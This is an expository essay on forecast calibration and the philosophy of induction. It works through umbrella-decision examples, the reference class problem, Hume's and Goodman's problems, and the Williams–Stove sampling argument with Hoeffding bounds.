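As before, carrying an umbrella is the better choice whenever the rain forecast p is above 0.25. For the totals to match, the forecasts above 0.25 must add up to the number of rainy days among the days they were made for, and the same must hold for the forecasts below 0.25.

Other people have other thresholds. If someone loses 10 units of utility by getting wet, instead of 3, she should carry an umbrella whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A weather service can't know everyone's utilities, but it doesn't need to, because forecasts that are calibrated at each level are also calibrated on both sides of every threshold. Höltgen thinks this is why calibration at each level matters so much in practice.

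With the 80/20 forecaster, the threshold policy yields the total of −40 calculated earlier, while never carrying an umbrella would yield −150. If it rains on 11 of the 20% days instead of 10, the threshold policy yields 3 less than expected.

The condition becomes harder to meet when utilities depend on more than rain. Suppose umbrellas are useless in wind, so a wet, windy day has a utility of −3 even with an umbrella. Half of the 50 days with an 80% forecast are windy. It rains on all 25 windy days but only 15 of the 25 calm ones. That is 40 of the 50 days, so the forecaster is still calibrated at 80%. A listener who carries an umbrella on all 50 days expects 25 × (−2.6) = −65 from the windy days and 25 × (−0.2) = −5 from the calm ones. She gets −75 and −10, a total 15 lower than she expected. To plan correctly, she would need forecasts calibrated separately on windy and calm days.

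Taken to its extreme, this demand is impossible to meet in practice. Over 100 days, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose when to carry an umbrella. Comparing all of them in this way would require calibration on every day, which means forecasting 100% whenever it rains and 0% whenever it doesn't. Calibration is a realistic aim only because people choose among a few sensible policies.

### Whether calibration is good for anything more

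*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes algorithms that choose each forecast to correct past errors, without any insight into the future. Perdomo and Recht accept that calibration helps communication, because a listener can take "70%" to mean that such events have happened 70% of the time. Beyond this shared interpretation, they write, calibration "doesn't mean much". For example, a forecaster who always says 50% for a random string with equally many ones and zeros is perfectly calibrated, but they consider such forecasts essentially useless for making decisions.

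A forecaster can also withhold information for her own benefit and remain calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies forecasters who want to influence their audience and must stay calibrated to be believed. Suppose an analyst earns a commission whenever her client buys a share, and the client buys whenever the chance of a rise is at least 50%. The analyst knows that half the shares have an 80% chance of rising and the rest have a 20% chance. If she reports these chances, the client buys half the shares. If she says 50% for every share, she is still calibrated, and the client buys them all.

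Höltgen gives Perdomo and Recht three connected answers. One concerns swap regret, which measures how much a person could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as leaving the umbrella at home on every day she took it. When forecasts are calibrated at each level, someone who always takes the action with the highest expected utility could not have gained from any such change. Even the base rate is useful by this measure, so "essentially useless" is too strong. In the umbrella example, the listener who hears 50% every day learns to carry an umbrella every day, for a total of −50 instead of −150.

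His second answer is that calibrated forecasts lead to better decisions than miscalibrated ones that sort the cases equally well. This is true for some listeners, and for the others calibration never makes the result worse. The overconfident forecaster from earlier says 90% and 10% where 80% and 20% would be right. A listener with a threshold of 25% makes the same choices either way. But a listener whose payoff for getting wet is −6 has a threshold of 1/7, or about 14%. With the calibrated forecasts she carries an umbrella every day, for a total of −50. With the overconfident ones she leaves it at home on the 10% days, and her total is −10 − 60 = −70.

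The third answer is the utility result, since anyone who can assume calibration on the right sets can choose among policies by comparing the utility each will produce.

Perdomo and Recht prove a similar result for forecasts that match the outcomes on average after weighting each case by how much the outcome matters to the decision. Over T rounds, someone who acts on such forecasts as if they were true probabilities has a total loss at most 2B√(2T) larger than if she had always taken the single action that turned out best in hindsight. Here B is the most that the outcome can change the loss from any one action. If the loss is the squared error of a forecast, B is 1, so after 10,000 rounds her Brier score is at most about 0.028 worse than that of the best constant forecast. The theorem applies only if the amount at stake changes smoothly with the forecast, so this version doesn't cover a rule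 for carrying an umbrella that switches abruptly at 25%.

The two sides are therefore closer than their wording suggests. Both hold that forecasts help with a decision when they match the outcomes in the ways that matter to that decision. Perdomo and Recht stress that the benchmark may be poor, since the best constant action can still be bad. Höltgen accepts that calibration is not enough and that sharper forecasts allow better policies. With calibrated forecasts, the analyst's client can predict how many of her shares will rise, but she may still buy the wrong ones.

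### One person, several classes

Calibration always concerns a set of events, which causes trouble when someone wants a probability for one person. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell Bolinger's version of a rodeo puzzle that L. J. Cohen introduced in 1977. A thousand people attend the rodeo, but ten paid. Ten attendees are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three attendees are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 33% if we class him with the Canadians and 10% if we class him with the Scouts.

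The exact numbers happen to be enough to settle the question about Alfred. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must have been both. If eleven people had paid, the question would still be open.

This is the reference class problem. A person belongs to several classes with different frequencies, and the data alone don't determine which class to use. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help, because Alfred's contains only him. The more closely we require other people to resemble the person in question, the fewer of them there are to count.

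Some reference classes are clearly better than others. Roth and Tolbert cite the case of John Hope Franklin, a Black historian and member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so she may have relied on a real frequency. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so she could have told them from the members without error. No such feature is available in the rodeo case.

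Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability have other forms of the reference class problem, which many philosophers have regarded as a fatal flaw in frequentism alone. For example, someone who wants her degree of belief about Alfred to fit the evidence must still decide which frequency should guide it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that the difficulty with individual cases in medicine is knowing which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs, and that renaming propensities as beliefs doesn't remove it.

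Hájek concludes that probabilities are always conditional on some way of describing the case. His example is the chance that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis. Höltgen adds that even a fixed description may not determine the probability. Two mortality tables could give different answers for the same description.

Höltgen nevertheless denies that the reference class problem is really a problem. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so forecasters can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. This works well for a life insurer that needs to know how many of its customers will die next year. If it charges smokers and non-smokers different premiums, it needs a method that is calibrated on each group.

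But two methods can be calibrated on all the chosen sets and still give different forecasts for every person. Suppose a hospital wants to forecast which patients will have to return, and wants the forecasts to be calibrated among men and among women. In each sex, half the patients are young and half return. One model gives every young patient an 80% chance of returning and every old patient a 20% chance. Another reverses these percentages. Both are calibrated on men, on women and on all patients together, yet their forecasts for each person differ by 60 percentage points. Höltgen's advice gives the hospital no reason to prefer either model.

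Roth and Tolbert show how to reduce the disagreement by treating the patients on whom the models disagree as a new class to check. The models disagree about young patients in the same direction, so at least one of them must be far from the true frequency there. If 70% of young patients return, the second model is 50 points too low. Adding 50 points to its forecasts for young patients lowers its average squared error on them by 0.5² = 0.25, and its Brier score over all patients by half that. The hospital can then check the old patients in the same way and repeat until the models nearly agree.

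The process must end, because each correction lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount and no Brier score can fall below zero. In Roth and Tolbert's example, both models start with Brier scores of at most 0.1, and the aim is for them to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of people. Ignoring constant factors, achieving this with 95% confidence takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases. Recording more information about each person doesn't increase the number of cases needed, but the cases must be a random sample from the population that the hospital wants to forecast.

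This repairs Höltgen's reply for anyone who makes many forecasts and has plenty of data. The hospital never has to choose arbitrarily between two equally well-supported models that disagree about a large share of its patients. The problem remains for a single person, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge. Two models that agree about 95% of people may still disagree about Jolie, and a forecast about Alfred can't be checked against other Canadian former Scouts at the rodeo because there are none.

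## Hume's and Goodman's problems for a forecaster's track record

The hospital can sample last year's patients to reconcile its two models, but next year's haven't fallen ill yet, so it has to assume they will resemble the earlier ones. Everyone who relies on a track record makes a similar assumption. David Hume argued that no reasoning supports it. Two centuries later, Nelson Goodman added that even if we grant the assumption, it doesn't determine which method to trust.

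### Hume's argument

Hume published the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and gave a shorter version in his *Enquiry* of 1748. In his best-known example, bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume writes in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea* that if reason leads us to this expectation, it must rely on the principle that cases we have not experienced "must resemble those, of which we have had experience". Philosophers now call this the uniformity principle.

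Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument from eight premises, which say roughly this:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative or probable.
2. The inference from past bread to the next loaf presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. One can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction. (So no demonstrative argument establishes it.)
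5. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that principle.
6. An argument may not presuppose what it is meant to establish. (So no probable argument establishes the principle either.)
7. If there is no argument for the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from past bread to the next loaf.
8. Without such a chain of reasoning, the inference is not justified.

It follows that we are not justified in expecting the next loaf to nourish us.

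On Henderson's reading, probable reasoning appeals to observation and demonstrative reasoning does not. Hume supports premise 4 by imagining changes in nature that nobody expects but that involve no contradiction. For example, something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow could taste of salt or burn like fire. For premise 5, he argues that nature's past uniformity is evidence about tomorrow only if tomorrow will resemble the past, so using that uniformity to show that tomorrow will resemble the past is "going in a circle".

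Hume also rejects a reply that many people still find natural, that bread nourishes because of something in its make-up, which the next loaf will share. He answers that we see only the loaf's colour and texture, and he asks why these should go with the same hidden make-up next time. A chemist could look deeper than Hume could, but she would be assuming that the laws of chemistry will hold tomorrow.

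Hume didn't want people to stop relying on experience. He thought that habit makes us expect what we have seen before, and that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. Some scholars therefore think he was describing how the mind works and never meant to assert premise 8. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, hardly anyone before the twentieth century thought Hume had found a problem with induction.

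### The same argument about calibration

According to Höltgen, a forecaster needs the inductive assumption that a prediction method that has repeatedly been calibrated, at least approximately, on some sets of events will be calibrated on similar sets in the future. This assumption is weaker than Hume's principle. It requires only that the average gap between forecasts and outcomes stay small, so low pressure need not always bring rain.

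Hume's argument still applies to a forecaster's track record. We expect rain on about 40 of the next 50 days that the 80/20 forecaster marks 80%, but all 50 could be dry without contradiction, so no demonstrative argument rules that out. Past experience that methods with good records have usually stayed calibrated is itself a track record, and it supports our expectation only if methods will keep behaving as they have.

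Some philosophers accept this circle. They say that the argument doesn't use its conclusion as a premise but only follows a rule, "expect what has worked to go on working", and that we can follow a reliable rule without first proving that it is reliable. But, as Henderson explains, a perverse rule can be supported in the same way. Someone might always trust the forecaster with the worst record, and this policy might have failed nearly every time. Her rule treats past failure as a reason to expect success, so she expects the policy to succeed from now on. Defenders of the circular argument reply that they never hoped to convert her, and that the argument only checks whether our own beliefs fit together.

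### Why probabilities don't escape the argument

Hume's argument applies to probabilistic forecasts as well as definite predictions. One dry day can't refute an 80% forecast of rain, but the claim that the forecaster will be calibrated over 50 such days implies that about 40 of them will be wet. That is a claim about the world, like the claim that bread will nourish us, and 50 dry days would count heavily against it.

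Hume's problem also applies to the weaker claim that the forecaster will *probably* be calibrated. He describes a die with one figure on four faces and another on the remaining two. We want to say that the first figure is more likely to come up, and Hume asks what "more likely" means here. If it means only that more faces carry that figure, the statement is true but merely describes the die. If it means that the figure will come up more often, we need an argument for it. He treats observed frequencies the same way. Someone who has seen 19 out of 20 ships return to port will picture 19 of the next 20 returning, and Hume thinks that only habit makes her carry the proportion over.

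The axioms of probability alone don't let us learn from a record. Suppose we give the same probability to every possible sequence of wet and dry days over 101 days, and the first 100 days turn out to be wet. Two of the sequences begin that way, one ending with a wet day and one with a dry day, so the probability of rain on the last day is still 50%. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, traces this observation to the logician George Boole in 1854. Someone who starts with these probabilities is coherent, but no track record, however long, will change her forecast.

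To learn anything, a forecaster must favour some sequences of outcomes over others before she sees the evidence. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, regards this as Hume's real discovery: a sound inference from past to future always needs an added assumption that gives more weight to some of the possibilities that fit the data.

### Where the answers break the argument

One group of answers rejects premise 8, that a justified inference needs a chain of reasoning to its conclusion. Hume showed that no demonstrative argument proves that the next loaf will nourish us. A demonstrative argument might still prove that this is highly probable, and that could be enough to justify the inference. Donald Williams tried to supply such an argument by reasoning from large samples, and David Stove later developed it.

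Bruno de Finetti's work on exchangeability also derives probable conclusions by calculation. But Henderson points out that exchangeability looks like a precise way of saying that the past resembles the future. If so, the calculation contradicts none of Hume's premises and only shows what follows from accepting the uniformity principle. Howson thinks we can't do better. In his view, there is a sound logic of induction, but it cannot justify its own starting assumptions. Using the probability axioms to derive calibrated forecasts from others has the same limit, because some forecasts must be calibrated to begin with.

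John Norton and others reject premise 2 because they deny that all inductive inferences share one principle. The future resembles the past only in some respects. For example, a woman of 39 has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but that gives her no reason to expect to be under 40 on her next one. On this view, each inference relies on its own narrower assumption, such as that low pressure brings rain. If so, Hume made the same mistake as someone who concludes that one woman is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother.

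This removes the circularity, since we can support one narrow assumption with evidence that depends on another. The rain forecaster can appeal to the physics of rising air, and the physicist to laboratory experiments. But each new assumption also needs support. Elliott Sober thinks this leaves us no better off, whereas Norton argues that the series of assumptions ends harmlessly. This answer at least gives someone deciding whether to trust a weather forecast specific assumptions to check.

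Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's whole argument and looked for a weaker kind of justification. He compared us to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but does know that nothing else could. If an event has a stable long-run frequency, then someone who keeps projecting the observed frequency will eventually get close to it. But so will someone who adds 30 percentage points to the observed frequency for the first million observations and nothing after that. Reichenbach's argument is therefore very little help in deciding what to forecast tomorrow. Gerhard Schurz later revived the idea by looking for the best policy among the prediction methods available to a person.

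Foster and Vohra's theorem avoids premise 2 in another way, by assuming nothing about the weather. But it doesn't help us decide whether a meteorologist who uses some other method will stay calibrated.

### Goodman's new riddle

Even if somebody answered Hume by showing that patterns in our observations tend to continue, we would still have to know which ones. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, notes that whatever we have observed fits indefinitely many patterns, and that they can't all continue.

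Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before that date. No grue object has to change colour. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. If we expect emeralds to keep being green, we predict that those first observed after the date will be green, but if we expect them to keep being grue, we predict that those will be blue.

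Neth shows how the riddle arises for someone who reasons with probabilities. Two emeralds are each either green or blue. Call an emerald grue if it is green and we see it first, or blue and we see it second. Before looking, a person has to give a probability to each of the four possible sequences. Here are three ways to do it, each of which treats something as equally likely:

| Equally likely | Green, green | Green, blue | Blue, green | Blue, blue | Chance that the second is green if the first is |
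|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Every number of green emeralds (0, 1 or 2) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Every number of grue emeralds (0, 1 or 2) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three people obey the axioms and give the first emerald a 50% chance of being green. After seeing a green emerald, one becomes more confident that the next will be green, another becomes less confident, and the third doesn't change her mind.

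### A method that reverses its forecasts

The same thing can happen with prediction methods. Let p be the 80/20 forecaster's method. Let q be a method that gives the same forecasts as p until the end of this year, and 1 minus p's probability from 1 January. When p gives an 80% chance of rain in January, q gives 20%.

Until then, no statistic can separate p from q, because they have the same calibration error on every set of days, the same sharpness and the same Brier score. From 1 January their forecasts differ on every day except those when p gives exactly 50%. Suppose the weather goes on as before for 100 days. p has a Brier score of 0.16, as in the earlier example. It rains on 80% of the days when q gives 20%, and on 20% of the days when q gives 80%, so q scores 0.52. If the link between the measurements and the rain instead reverses on 1 January, p scores 0.52 and q scores 0.16.

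Even then, the sum of the forecasts might not distinguish the two methods. If 50 of 100 days are wet, both methods are calibrated on the full set, like the hospital's two models, but they can't both be calibrated at each level.

Höltgen's inductive assumption therefore can't hold for every method with a good record. The problem also extends beyond two methods, because for any probability there is a method that matches p up to today and gives that probability for rain tomorrow. Past calibration alone supports all of these forecasts equally. Roth and Tolbert's procedure for reconciling models can't help, because it needs past cases on which the models disagreed, and here there are none.

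Höltgen's assumption mentions "similar" sets, so we could count a low-pressure day in January as similar to one in December. But someone who trusts q can describe the days differently. They could call a day "rainish" if it is wet and falls before 1 January, or dry and falls on or after that date. Given low pressure, q always gives an 80% chance of a rainish day, so in this vocabulary q treats similar days alike and p is the method that reverses. Höltgen grants that we need experience to choose a sensible notion of similarity, and says he isn't trying to solve either Hume's riddle or Goodman's.

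### The usual replies

Goodman replied that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used it in many past predictions. When two equally well-supported predictions conflict, we should keep the one with the better-entrenched terms. This standard clearly favours p, since forecasters have long used "rain" and nobody has used "rainish". The rule describes scientific practice quite well, but it assumes that we should keep relying on the words people have relied on before, and a sceptic like Hume will ask for a reason to assume this.

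Other philosophers hold that some properties are natural, meaning that things that share them really are alike. David Lewis developed this view, which has the advantage of not depending on anyone's vocabulary. We can recognise rain without consulting a calendar, which may be a sign that rain is more natural than rainishness. But this reply assumes that natural properties are the ones whose patterns continue, and that we can tell which properties are natural. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave us a good sense of similarity, because animals that grouped things badly tended to die. That may explain our success so far, but animals that sorted things by grue, with a date still in the future, would have survived just as well.

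A third reply is that p is preferable because it is simpler, since describing q takes everything in p plus a date. In the rainish vocabulary, though, describing p requires the date. John Foster argues that a law restricted to one period is more mysterious than a law that holds at all times, but using this to favor p assumes that nature is not mysterious in that way.

Henderson describes a defence of simplicity on the grounds that starting with the simplest theory limits how many times a person might have to change her mind. The defence doesn't claim that simple theories are more likely to be true. Suppose emeralds are either all green or green up to some unknown date and blue afterwards. A person who begins by guessing "all green" will have to change her mind at most once, when she sees a blue emerald. A person who begins by guessing that the change comes on 1 January may have to change her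 mind twice, first when January's emeralds are green and again if March's are blue. The result depends on the list of possibilities. If emeralds were either all grue or grue up to some unknown date and not afterwards, the best first guess would be "all grue".

Neth considers a reply based on sampling. If we pick emeralds at random, and their colours don't depend on when we look at them, we shouldn't be certain that the green ones will come first. This is a good reason to reject grue for stones already in the ground. It helps a weather forecaster much less, because every day in her record comes before 1 January and she can't draw days at random from the past and the future together.

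In practice, people reject q because nothing they know about the weather would reverse the link between air pressure and rain on 1 January. A method that reverses can be the right one when the forecaster has different knowledge. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Someone forecasting that August which side of the road a Swedish car would be on needed a method that gave the left nearly 100% until that date and nearly 0% afterwards, although a simpler method that always gave the left nearly 100% had an equally good record. This fits Norton's view that particular facts support particular inferences, but our knowledge of the atmosphere and of Swedish drivers also comes from induction.

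After the date, the evidence quickly separates the methods. If it rains on 8 of the first 10 January days to which p gives an 80% chance of rain, that result is 4,096 times more probable under p than under q. But other methods match p's whole record up to then and reverse in February.

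## The argument that most large samples resemble the whole

Donald Williams published his answer to Hume in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove improved it in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). In outline, the argument runs:

1. Most large samples closely match the population they come from.
2. This is a large sample.
3. So this sample probably matches its population.

For a forecaster, the sample is her track record and the population is all her forecasts, past and future. Step 1 is a theorem, and we can check step 2 by counting, so the dispute is mostly about whether step 3 follows.

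### Why most large samples match

A sample matches its population if the share of cases with some property is nearly the same in both. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* gives the example of an urn holding 95 white balls and 5 black ones, where a sample matches if its share of white balls is within 5 percentage points of 95%. A sample of 10 fails to match only if it contains at least two black balls, which is true of 7.7% of possible samples of that size. A sample of 30 fails only if it contains at least four black balls, which is true of 2.7%. Every sample of 50 matches, because it would need six black balls to fail and the urn holds only five.

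The same thing happens in large populations. Millican explains in *Hume, Induction, and Probability* (1996) that Williams considered samples of 10,000. At least 95% of these samples come within 1 percentage point of the share of the population that has the property. Stove considered samples of 250,000, and at least 99% of those come that close. These figures hold for any finite population, however large, whatever share of it has the property.

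The theorem remains true however nature changes. If snow begins to taste of salt tomorrow, the population of all snowfalls includes some salty ones, and most large samples from that whole population will contain about the same share of them as the population does.

### From most samples to this one

Williams got from "most samples" to "this sample" by using a rule that philosophers call the statistical syllogism or direct inference. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, and we know nothing else that matters, we should be 99% confident that the next ball drawn will be red. *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (Campbell and Franklin, 2004) defends the argument and explains how Williams extended this rule by imagining a second barrel that contains every possible sample of a given size. Taking a sample of 10,000 ravens is like drawing one item from this barrel. Since at least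 95% of the items match the raven population, we should be at least 95% confident that ours does. If 95% of our ravens are black, then probably between 94% and 96% of all ravens are.

Some early critics thought Williams had covertly reversed an inference, because the theorem starts from the population and he wanted to start from the sample. Millican sides with Williams on this point. The reversal is only arithmetic, because if the sample's share is within 1 point of the population's, then the population's share is within 1 point of the sample's.

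Henderson still sees a gap in this argument, which the philosopher Ian Hacking described. If most samples resemble the whole, someone who always expects her sample to resemble it will usually be right, but it doesn't follow that she should still expect this after seeing what her sample contains.

Suppose the person who gives every sequence of wet and dry days the same probability is about to observe 100 days out of 200. She should be more than 99% sure that the share of wet days in her sample will be within 10 points of the share in all 200, since she expects both to be near half. If all 100 days turn out wet, she still gives each remaining day a 50% chance of being wet. Her sample would match the whole that closely only if at least 80 of the remaining 100 days were wet, and she gives that a chance of less than one in a billion. She can therefore accept that most samples match the whole and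 still learn nothing from her own. Williams also needs the premise that a match remains probable once we have seen the sample.

### Höltgen's version for calibration error

Höltgen applies the argument to the calibration error, which is an average of numbers between −1 and 1. He uses an inequality named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Take any finite population of numbers between a and b, and consider all the samples of d numbers that never use the same member twice. The share of samples whose average exceeds the population's average by ε or more is at most

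exp(−2dε² / (b − a)²).

For forecast errors, b − a = 2, so the bound is exp(−dε²/2). By symmetry, the same bound holds for samples whose average falls short by ε or more.

Suppose a method's forecasts run 20 points too high on average across the whole population, a calibration error of 0.2. A sample with an error below 0.05 understates this by more than 0.15. With 200 forecasts, the share of such samples is at most exp(−200 × 0.15² / 2) = exp(−2.25), or 10.5%, slightly more than the "less than 10%" that Höltgen states. With 500 forecasts, the bound is 0.4%, as he says.

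The actual share of misleading samples is usually far smaller. Suppose the method always forecasts an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on 60% of the days in a very large population. A sample of 200 days shows an error below 0.05 only if more than 150 of them are wet. The average sample has 120 wet days, and fewer than one sample in 100,000 has more than 150.

Höltgen also applies the argument in reverse, from a calibrated population to its parts. If ten methods are each calibrated on 1,000 events, all 10,000 forecasts together are calibrated too. Of all the ways to pick 1,000 of these forecasts, fewer than 1.4% give an average error of 0.1 or more in either direction. People who take forecasts from many sources, such as a weather service, a doctor and a bank, can therefore expect approximate calibration on most large mixtures, even if they use each source only a few times.

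### How many forecasts a record needs

The average error on a whole record can be small because large errors cancel, as they did for the forecaster who said 0% on every rainy day and 100% on every dry one. We therefore have to apply the bound to each level separately to learn about calibration at that level.

At a single level the bound is tighter. If every forecast is 80%, the error is either 0.8 or −0.2, so b − a = 1 and the bound becomes exp(−2dε²). Suppose a forecaster uses ten levels and wants the record at every level to be within 0.1 of the population. Each level could go wrong in two directions, which makes 20 possible failures. For the total chance of failure to stay under 5%, she needs

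20 × exp(−2d × 0.1²) ≤ 0.05,

which gives d = 300 forecasts per level, or 3,000 in all. If she makes one forecast a day and uses the levels equally often, that takes more than eight years. Halving the margin to 0.05 would take four times as many forecasts.

The table shows the margins that the bound gives with 95% assurance, in percentage points.

| Forecasts per level | Margin for one level | Margin for all of ten levels |
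|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 17.3 |
| 300 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

The 80/20 forecaster has only 50 forecasts at each level. It rained on 40 of her 80% days, so the bound shows only that the frequency of rain over all her 80% days is probably between about 61% and 99%. The bound is cautious because it holds for every possible population. For 50 independent days that each have an 80% chance of rain, the observed frequency differs from 80% by more than about 11 points only 5% of the time.

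The calculations also assume that the record is like a random draw from all the forecasts. Fifty consecutive days may include only a few separate spells of weather, and then the margins should be wider.

### Balls, ravens and days that haven't happened yet

Direct inference fails when we know something more about the case than the proportion. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* describes an urn with 999 white balls in one compartment and a single black ball in another. Someone who knows she is drawing from the black ball's compartment would be foolish to expect a white ball, even though she also knows that 99.9% of the balls in the urn are white. If we restricted the rule to people who know only the proportion, it would apply to nobody.

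Marcus Giaquinto made a similar point in his 1987 review of Stove's book. Suppose many ravens are not black, but they live in remote places, and people who see them mistake them for other birds. Most large samples of ravens would still match the population, but the samples people collect would contain too high a proportion of black ones. Giaquinto concluded that we may trust a sample only if we know that we were equally likely to get any other sample of the same size. In *Some remarks on the rationality of induction* (1990), Indurkhya likewise argues that Stove relied on an unstated assumption of randomness, and that Hume's sceptical thesis survives once we state it.

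The objection is especially serious for forecasts, because a track record contains only past cases. Millican argues that the counting argument fails once we use a sample from one part of the population to judge another. Suppose a forecaster will make 1,000 forecasts in her life and has made 500. There are about 10²⁹⁹ possible samples of 500, and in a typical one, about half the forecasts are still in the future. Her record is the only sample with no future forecasts. The theorem shows that nearly all the samples resemble the whole, but not that her record does.

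A large sample can fail to resemble the whole, as happened with the US seasonal outlooks of 1995 to 1998. The thirty years used to define normal weather came from a cooler and drier period.

### Whether we need to know that a sample is random

Campbell and Franklin reply that it is enough to have no reason to think a sample unrepresentative, and that we don't need to know it is random. We may take balls from anywhere in a barrel unless we have been told something that counts against the sample. If a reliable person tells us that the top layer is mostly blue, for example, we shouldn't trust a sample from the top.

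They imagine someone who decides to take ball number 85 from the barrel with 99 red balls. This method isn't random, because it would pick the same ball every time. She should still be 99% confident that the ball is red, unless she has a reason to think number 85 isn't. They say the same about a dog that fetches a ball. Someone might have trained it to avoid red, but it might equally have learned to avoid yellow or blue, and without evidence for any of these, the possibilities cancel out.

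On this view, Giaquinto's ravens show only that we can be unlucky, which the word "probably" already allows for. Campbell and Franklin respond differently to Indurkhya's main example, in which someone in a sealed room with a million balls passes one out through a slot, takes it back, and repeats this 3,000 times. The ball is black 95% of the time. Indurkhya thinks we shouldn't conclude anything about the balls in the room, since the person may be using the same two over and over. Campbell and Franklin agree that we should hesitate, but they say this is because the suspicious situation gives us a reason to doubt the sample.

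They explain scientific practice in the same way. Researchers who compare two kinds of seed choose at random which plots get which kind, because they know from experience that one side of a field can be more fertile. They don't randomise the colour of the seed packets, because nothing suggests that it affects growth. Pollsters question people from different areas because they have learned that opinions vary by area. Physicists who measure the density of a new substance don't repeat the measurement on every continent, because they have no reason to expect a different result.

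Campbell and Franklin also challenge people who trust only random samples to explain why they trust those. Such people presumably reason that most large random samples match their populations, that this is a large random sample, and that it therefore probably matches its population. Williams's argument has the same form without the word "random", so, they argue, anyone who accepts that form of reasoning for random samples should accept it in his argument too.

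The two arguments have the same form, but random drawing, unlike ignorance, makes a misleading large sample unlikely. If a researcher numbers every raven and has a lottery machine choose 1,000, the chance of a misleading sample is small wherever the black ones live. If she catches the nearest 1,000 instead, the chance depends on facts about ravens that she hasn't checked. Campbell and Franklin are right that people can rarely draw at random and still have to form some expectation. Their rule is sensible for everyday forecasting. Under it, someone with a summer's record of rain forecasts would be careful about winter, and otherwise rely on the record until she learned of a problem. That leaves open whether the rule also answers Hume, who asked why we should rely on any record.

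### Two methods with the same record

The method from the last section that reverses its forecasts on 1 January makes this harder. Suppose that before that date, it and the 80/20 forecaster's own method each made 500 forecasts of 80% and 500 of 20%, and both were calibrated at each level. From that date, the reversing method will give 20% on the next 500 days that she gives 80%.

For her method, these days are the second half of a population of 1,000 days marked 80%, and it rained on 80% of the first half. For the reversing method, they are the second half of a population of 1,000 days marked 20%, and it rained on 20% of the first half. By Hoeffding's bound, in more than 99.99% of the samples of 500 days from either population, the share of rainy days is within 10 points of the share in the whole population. By direct inference, it is therefore more than 99.99% probable that her 80% record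 matches its population to within 10 points, and equally probable that the reversing method's 20% record matches its own.

If her record matches, it will rain on more than 60% of the coming 500 days, and if the reversing method's record matches, it will rain on fewer than 40% of them. These claims can't both be true, so under the axioms their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but the probabilities assigned by direct inference add up to nearly 200%.

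Campbell and Franklin could answer that our knowledge of the atmosphere gives us a reason to distrust the reversing method's record. But that knowledge comes from experience, and Williams meant the argument to justify learning from experience, so they need it to work for someone who doesn't have that knowledge yet. Such a person has no more reason to suspect one record than the other, and Campbell and Franklin's rule leads her to a contradiction.

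They could also say that "days marked 80% by a method that changes on 1 January" isn't a proper population. This again appeals to natural properties, and it adds a premise that doesn't follow from counting samples.

### Williamson's use of direct inference

In *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, Williamson (2022) sets aside most of Hume's question and asks which inductive inferences we should draw. He thinks direct inference offers the most promising answer, but shows that it conflicts with the usual Bayesian rules.

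In his example, 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. We know that a man called Cheesewright is 21. Direct inference from the narrowest class we know he belongs to gives him a 17% chance of a cough. If we learned that he had tuberculosis, we would say 97%. If we learned that he didn't, the narrowest class with a known frequency would still be 21-year-olds, so we would say 17% again. Let s be the probability that he has tuberculosis. Bayesians require today's probability to be the average of the other two, weighted by how likely each case is:

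0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s).

This is true only if s = 0, so we would have to be certain that he doesn't have tuberculosis.

Williamson recognizes that if people with tuberculosis cough more than average, everyone else must cough less, which is a reason to doubt the second 17%. But he points out that the same reasoning would let someone undermine any direct inference. They would only have to tell us that some features make a cough more likely and that Cheesewright doesn't have all of them. That is true of almost anyone, yet it would force us below 17%, and we wouldn't know how far below.

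He solves this by giving up the Bayesian rule. Each body of evidence gets its own probabilities, which obey the axioms but needn't all come from a single starting set by conditional probability. The contradiction disappears because the three numbers no longer have to satisfy one equation. However, his reasoner doesn't always update by conditional probability, and so isn't coherent in the full sense.

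To learn from a sample, Williamson's reasoner first chooses a confidence level, based on how bad a mistake would be. She then uses standard statistics to calculate a range from the sample, with a method whose ranges contain the true frequency in that proportion of samples. If she knows nothing more relevant about her sample, direct inference lets her accept that the true frequency lies in the range. Finally, she forecasts the value in the range closest to 50%, so that she commits herself no further than the evidence requires.

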